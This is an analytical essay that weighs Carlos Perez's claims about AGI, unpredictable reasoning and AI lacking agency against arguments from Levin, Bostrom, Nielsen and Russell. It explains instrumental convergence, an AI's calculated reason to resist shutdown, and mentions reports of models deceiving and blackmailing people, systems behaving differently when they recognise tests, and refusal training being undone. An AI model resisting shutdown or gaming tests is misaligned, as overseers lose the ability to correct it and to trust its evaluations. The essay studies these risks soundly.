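Perez made his most enthusiastic claim, that "you pretty much have AGI", after debugging code with Claude 3.7, a model that Anthropic released in February 2025. He also reported that the model became confused when the code contained two solutions to the same problem, which can easily happen in a program under repair. For example, if an old routine for reading dates remains in the code beside its replacement, a model might correct the old one repeatedly without fixing the fault, because the program no longer uses it.

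The weakness matters because a programmer often has to establish which parts of a program are in use before changing anything. Debugging is also unusually forgiving, because the programmer can run the code after every attempt and try again if the fault remains. As with Lean, one success can outweigh many failures, so debugging is a good guide to what a model can do at its best but a poor guide to how often it fails. General intelligence covers all intellectual work, including tasks that offer no such test. Perez's report is evidence of a useful programming assistant, but one person's experience of debugging cannot support the larger claim of general intelligence.

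### Whether reasoning can be predicted

In December 2024 Perez argued that reasoning is inherently unpredictable. The argument turns on computational irreducibility, a term from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find out its state after n steps with much less work than going through all n steps. The argument then needs these premises:

1. Reasoning is a computation that proceeds in steps.
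2. Some computations are irreducible.
3. Reasoning is one of them.

It follows that nobody can know what a reasoner will conclude without doing essentially the same reasoning.

The premise that reasoning proceeds in steps is reasonable for reasoning models, which write out their steps. The claim that irreducible processes exist is also well supported. A standard example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple rules. People have built working computers inside it, so Alan Turing's results on what computers cannot decide apply to it, and no general method can determine for every pattern whether it will eventually die out.

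Even without a general method, some particular cases have shortcuts. Three live cells in a row alternate between horizontal and vertical, so we can predict that a horizontal row will be horizontal again after a million steps. Reasoning can have shortcuts too. A person solving the puzzle about lilies that double every day might count through all ten days, but someone who knows that the lilies cover 1/2^d of the lake d days before the end can predict that person's answer without following the count. The third premise is therefore false of reasoning in general, although it may hold for some reasoning.

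On questions with one right answer, good reasoning should make a reasoner easier to predict, since anyone who knows the answer knows what a good reasoner will conclude. Humanity's First Exam supports this. When Gemini 4 Carbon did more reasoning, its overall family score rose from 63.1% to 80.5%, so its answers became more consistent. About half of the shortfall across all the models came from questions that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Models vary in this way mainly because operators usually have them choose words partly at random. Irreducibility doesn't explain the variation, because an irreducible process can still give the same result every time it runs.

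The argument also depends on what one is trying to predict. A club player cannot predict the moves of a strong chess program, because if she could, she would play as well as it does, but she can confidently predict that it will beat her. After AlphaGo Zero beat its predecessor a hundred times in a row, a spectator who knew nothing about Go could have predicted the winner of the next game.

Perez's conclusion holds best for unsolved problems. Nobody could predict every step of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without already having the proof. But mathematicians can know beforehand that any proof the proof checker Lean accepts will contain only valid steps. Some properties of reasoning can therefore be predicted even when its steps can't, and the important question for safety is whether good conduct can be one of those properties.

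## Agency, empathy and the danger from AI

Perez has described current AI as having no goals of its own, which would make its good conduct easier to predict. He gave his reasons for this view in *chat with Carlos E Perez about the TAME framework*, an episode of a podcast by Michael Levin, a biologist and professor at Tufts University. TAME (Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere) is Levin's framework for placing the minds of cells, animals and machines on one scale. He studies how cells solve problems together, with applications in birth defects, regeneration and cancer, according to *michael levin*, a profile by the computing society ACM.

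The podcast's page gives no date for the recording, and The Levin Lab's *Conversations and Guests*, a partial list of Levin's talks, omits it. The conversation probably took place in 2023, since Levin mentions his paper with Jamie Davies on engineering with "agential materials", published early that year. He also describes people suddenly confronted by linguistic intelligence, which fits the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The transcript is machine-generated and, according to the podcast, may contain errors in the words and in who spoke them. Levin gives most of the long answers. Perez mainly asks questions and sums up, so he makes his own argument in short remarks spread over about forty minutes.

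### Intelligence without agency

Perez said that until recently, humans were the only known example of general intelligence. Because humans also have agency, psychologists built models in which intelligence and agency go together, and could not conceive of one without the other. Now there is something that appears generally intelligent but is "completely devoid of agency". In his view, people who expect it to wipe out humanity cannot imagine an intelligence unlike their own. They know that humans could exterminate every other kind of agent, so they expect a machine to do what people might do in its place.

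Levin had begun by explaining why living things have so much agency. As a graduate student he scratched duck embryos with a needle. At that stage an embryo is a disc of about 50,000 cells, which normally cooperate to build one duck. The scratches divide the disc into islands whose cells cannot sense those on other islands, so each island organises itself as a separate embryo. When the scratches heal, the result is twins or triplets. The genes do not fix the number of individuals in advance, and the cells have to work out where each one ends. A robot never has to do this, because its engineers decide where its body stops and what it can sense.

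He also described a feedback loop in evolution. When he moved a tadpole's mouth to one side, it moved back during development, so a mutation that misplaced the mouth would do little harm. Natural selection then does not easily separate good genes from good repairs, and mostly improves the repairs. Levin thinks this explains planarian flatworms, which have very messy genomes yet regenerate reliably and resist cancer. Living things therefore solve problems at every level from the cell up, and must keep finding energy or die.

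Perez concluded that deep learning lacks this kind of material to start from because it is "just calculus and linear algebra". That description is true, but a description of the parts seldom reveals what the whole can do. The Go program AlphaGo Zero is also linear algebra, and it steers every game towards a win. Levin later made the same point about the paramecium, a single-celled organism in which an observer finds only chemistry and physics.

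Levin agreed that present machines differ from living things, but he saw no reason why engineers could not build machines that are more like living things. Perez accepted this. He said that a system trained on a curriculum in which it had to survive would learn how, and he asked whether that would produce an AGI with agency. This is a large concession, because it makes the absence of agency a result of training choices that developers could change.

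Levin would not answer yes or no, because he thinks agency comes in degrees. Current systems, he said, have "extremely low agency". He also defines intelligence as skill at solving problems in pursuit of goals, which rules out intelligence without any agency, so his disagreement with Perez is partly about words. To compare systems, he offers the "cognitive light cone", the size in space and time of the biggest goals a system can pursue. A chatbot that answers one question has a goal that lasts until the end of the reply. A coding agent may spend hours repairing a program, across many files and failed attempts. Both can run on the same network, and the difference comes from the tools and instructions that developers add. By this measure, agency can grow a good deal without anyone training a system to survive. Perez's own six stages of free will also treat self-direction as a matter of degree.

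His phrase "completely devoid" is still defensible if agency requires having goals of one's own, since a person gives the coding agent its task. The important question for safety is whether an assigned goal is any less dangerous than one the agent forms itself.

### Danger without human motives

Explaining why people fear something does not show that they are wrong to fear it. Perez may be right that many people picture AI as a rival tribe, but the best-known argument for existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future) does not depend on that picture. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument famous in 2014 with the example of an AI that is asked to make paperclips, with no other limits on its behaviour, and uses up all the material on the planet to do so. As Butterick sums it up in *Domination*, Bostrom separated the risk from agency, because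 an AI can cause a catastrophe incidentally while pursuing another goal.

Suppose a system will achieve its goal with probability p if it keeps running, and with a lower probability q if somebody switches it off. If it always chooses whatever makes success most likely, it has a reason to prevent the switch-off, and the strength of that reason is p − q. This is true whatever the goal is, so a machine that makes paperclips and one that looks for a cure for malaria have the same kind of reason to stay on. Money, computing power and freedom from interference also raise p for most goals. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. In his concession, Perez assumed that a system would have to learn survival from a special curriculum. If this argument is right, a system that plans well enough will try to survive as a by-product of almost any long-running task.

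This calculation applies only if the system plans ahead, understands that people can switch it off, and has not yet finished its goal. Once a report due at noon is complete, for example, p − q falls to zero. Developers may also be able to train a system to value obeying a stop order more than the p − q it would gain by resisting. A network that answers one question and then stops barely meets these conditions, so Perez's reassurance was reasonable for the chatbots of 2023, but it is weaker for agents that work towards a result over many steps.

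In a thread on X, Perez took the contrast between AI and people further, arguing that human-like AGI would be only a module through which a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, relates to people. This fits his view that people who fear AI lack imagination, because most of such a mind would be nothing like ours. But people who dealt only with the human-like module would learn little about the rest of the system, just as a bank's customers learn little about its investments from a courteous call centre. Anyone who refuses to infer from human motives that an AI would be hostile should therefore also not treat the module's human manners as evidence that the whole system is kind.

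Recent reports describe language models deceiving, threatening and blackmailing people, which many take as evidence of malign agency. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) question that interpretation and look for an explanation in the structures of human interaction that the models have learned. This supports Perez's view that the machines lack human motives, but it complicates his explanation of why people fear them. A network that learns from the record of human conduct may bully and lie as people do without sharing any of their needs. In that case, people who imagine AI as another humanity would sometimes be right about how it behaves, even though they misunderstand what it is.

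### Human error and human intent

When Perez asked whether the race towards AGI was an existential risk, Levin said it could be, but that people would be at fault. He noted that leaded petrol put lead into everyone's body and other chemicals made a hole in the ozone layer, although these substances had no intent to do harm. People might also put software in charge of something important and discover too late that it could fail in an unexpected way. The disaster would then come "because of our intelligence, not because of its intelligence". He did not think anyone could stop the research, and he wanted people to learn how to deal with minds unlike their own.

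Lead is dangerous without being an agent, but agency can make a danger worse. Software that plans might look for a way round a government ban, which leaded petrol cannot do. Levin also compared building AI to having children, since parents have little control over what their children will do in the world. But a child cannot make a million copies of itself, and parents can draw on thousands of generations of experience with what children become.

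Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, is more concerned with what people might do on purpose. He argues that the basic danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it would confer, whether people or runaway machines use that power. One of his examples is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained in science. Its leaders went from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it. Police found enough of the nerve gas sarin to kill over four million people, according to a historian Nielsen quotes, but the cult's attacks killed only dozens. Nielsen fears that ASI would give such groups the competence they have lacked.

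Developers can train a system to refuse such requests, but Nielsen thinks others can easily undo that training. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made an openly available model far more helpful with pandemic agents. Armies and some open-source groups may also want models that withhold nothing. Perez's point about agency offers no protection here, because a machine with no goals will still help a murderer unless somebody has trained it to refuse and nobody has undone that training.

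The size of this risk depends on whether there is a "recipe for ruin", Nielsen's name for a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity. Nobody knows of one, but his candidates include mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary molecules, which some scientists believe immune systems would fail to recognise. Many of the scientists who had been working on basic elements of mirror life have publicly abandoned that work. This example also supports Nielsen's opponents, because people noticed the danger and stopped before anyone had built it. Nielsen accepts that societies usually cope with new dangers as they arise, but he doubts whether institutions could keep up if ASI quickly made discoveries that would otherwise take centuries. He bases this doubt on historical analogies and has no measurements to support it.

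He also rejects the assumption that developers will keep agency out of their machines. Personal assistants, military robots and trading systems all work better with more agency, so companies have a commercial reason to add it. People have already entrusted grave decisions to much cruder devices, such as Dead Hand, a system the Soviet Union designed to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders.

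More controversially, Nielsen argues that some work on alignment, making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend, has increased the danger. Training on human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to become a mass product, and its success drew enormous sums into a race for more powerful systems. He does not want developers to release unaligned machines, but he thinks many of them wrongly assume that controlling AI makes people safe from it. His history is plausible, but less alignment work would not necessarily make people safer now, because the race is already well funded and badly behaved systems would add to the danger.

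Perez thinks that people fear extinction because they imagine a machine with human ambitions, but Nielsen observes that many people dismiss the risk because they find a rogue machine implausible. If Nielsen is right, both groups are wrong to treat the machine's ambitions as the main issue.

### Putting humans first in law

Perez asked Levin whether the law could deal with the problem. He suggested that if civilisation's purpose is to ensure humanity's survival, it would give humans legal priority over every other general intelligence. He had already taken up law in his 2017 book, *Artificial Intuition*, whose last chapter, "Human Compatible AI", has sections on "Decisions and Responsibility" and "AI Regulation", although these headings do not show which rules he favoured.

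Levin objected that such a law would have to define a human. He imagined someone who is 98% human, with a brain chip that helps control a wheelchair, and a robot vacuum cleaner that is 98% machine, with some human brain cells that help it get around. He thought every mixture in between was possible. He wants to preserve the capacity to care actively about the well-being of others, and he does not mind what people do to their genes or bodies as long as that capacity never shrinks. Perez, who wrote *Artificial Empathy*, took this to mean that anyone below a minimum level of compassion would be disqualified from citizenship. Levin replied that society already works this way, since a dog has some protection but is not a full member.

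That is mistaken about present law. A newborn cannot care about anyone's well-being but is still a full legal person, and a heartless adult is still a citizen. A blurred boundary does not rule out giving humans priority either. The law already draws lines across gradual changes. Levin's example was that people become adults on their eighteenth birthday. Nearly everyone alive today is also clearly on the human side of any line. Perez's suggestion has a different weakness, which is that a law can restrain AI through the companies that build and run it only while those companies are in control. He was trying to answer the fear that they might lose control.

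Compassion would also be difficult to measure in a machine. A language model can write a kind letter to a stranger because it has learned from many such letters, whether or not it cares about anyone. A useful test would have to show what a system does when caring about somebody makes its task harder.

### What developers could promise

If reasoning is as unpredictable as Perez argued, developers cannot list in advance everything an agent will decide to do. They can test samples of its behaviour, but this gives limited assurance. A system that fails at a rate f has a (1 − f)ⁿ chance of passing all of n independent tests, and this chance stays above 5% for any f up to about 3/n. A system that passes 3,000 tests could therefore still fail once in a thousand uses.

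This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, but a system that recognises a test may behave differently during it. If it does, even a long series of passed tests is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

Developers who restrict what a system can do do not have to predict what it will think. An agent with no internet access cannot submit code to a stranger's project, whatever it concludes. Such limits make the agent less useful, and they work only for acts that a program can recognise. A fixed rule can block messages to outside addresses, but it cannot check whether the messages it allows are honest.

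The final section of *Artificial Intuition* is titled "Provably Beneficial AI", a phrase associated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell proposes machines that try to satisfy human preferences but start out uncertain what those preferences are. Suppose such a machine is considering an action that, as far as it knows, is equally likely to be worth 3 or −2 to its owner. Acting immediately is worth 0.5 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it lets the owner decide, and the owner allows the action only when it is good, the average is half of 3, or 1.5. The machine therefore does best by leaving the owner in control of the off switch, the opposite of what the paperclip machine would do. More generally, if u is the unknown value of the action to the owner, letting such an owner decide is worth the average of max(u, 0), which is never lower than the larger of 0 and the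 average of u.

This result does not require anyone to foresee the machine's reasoning, so Perez's argument about unpredictability does not refute it. Its assumptions are easier to challenge. The machine gains nothing by waiting for its owner's decision once it is certain what the owner wants, and it has a reason to act alone if the owner often misjudges. Developers would also have to establish that a trained network has the aim Russell describes, which nobody can yet reliably determine from its weights.
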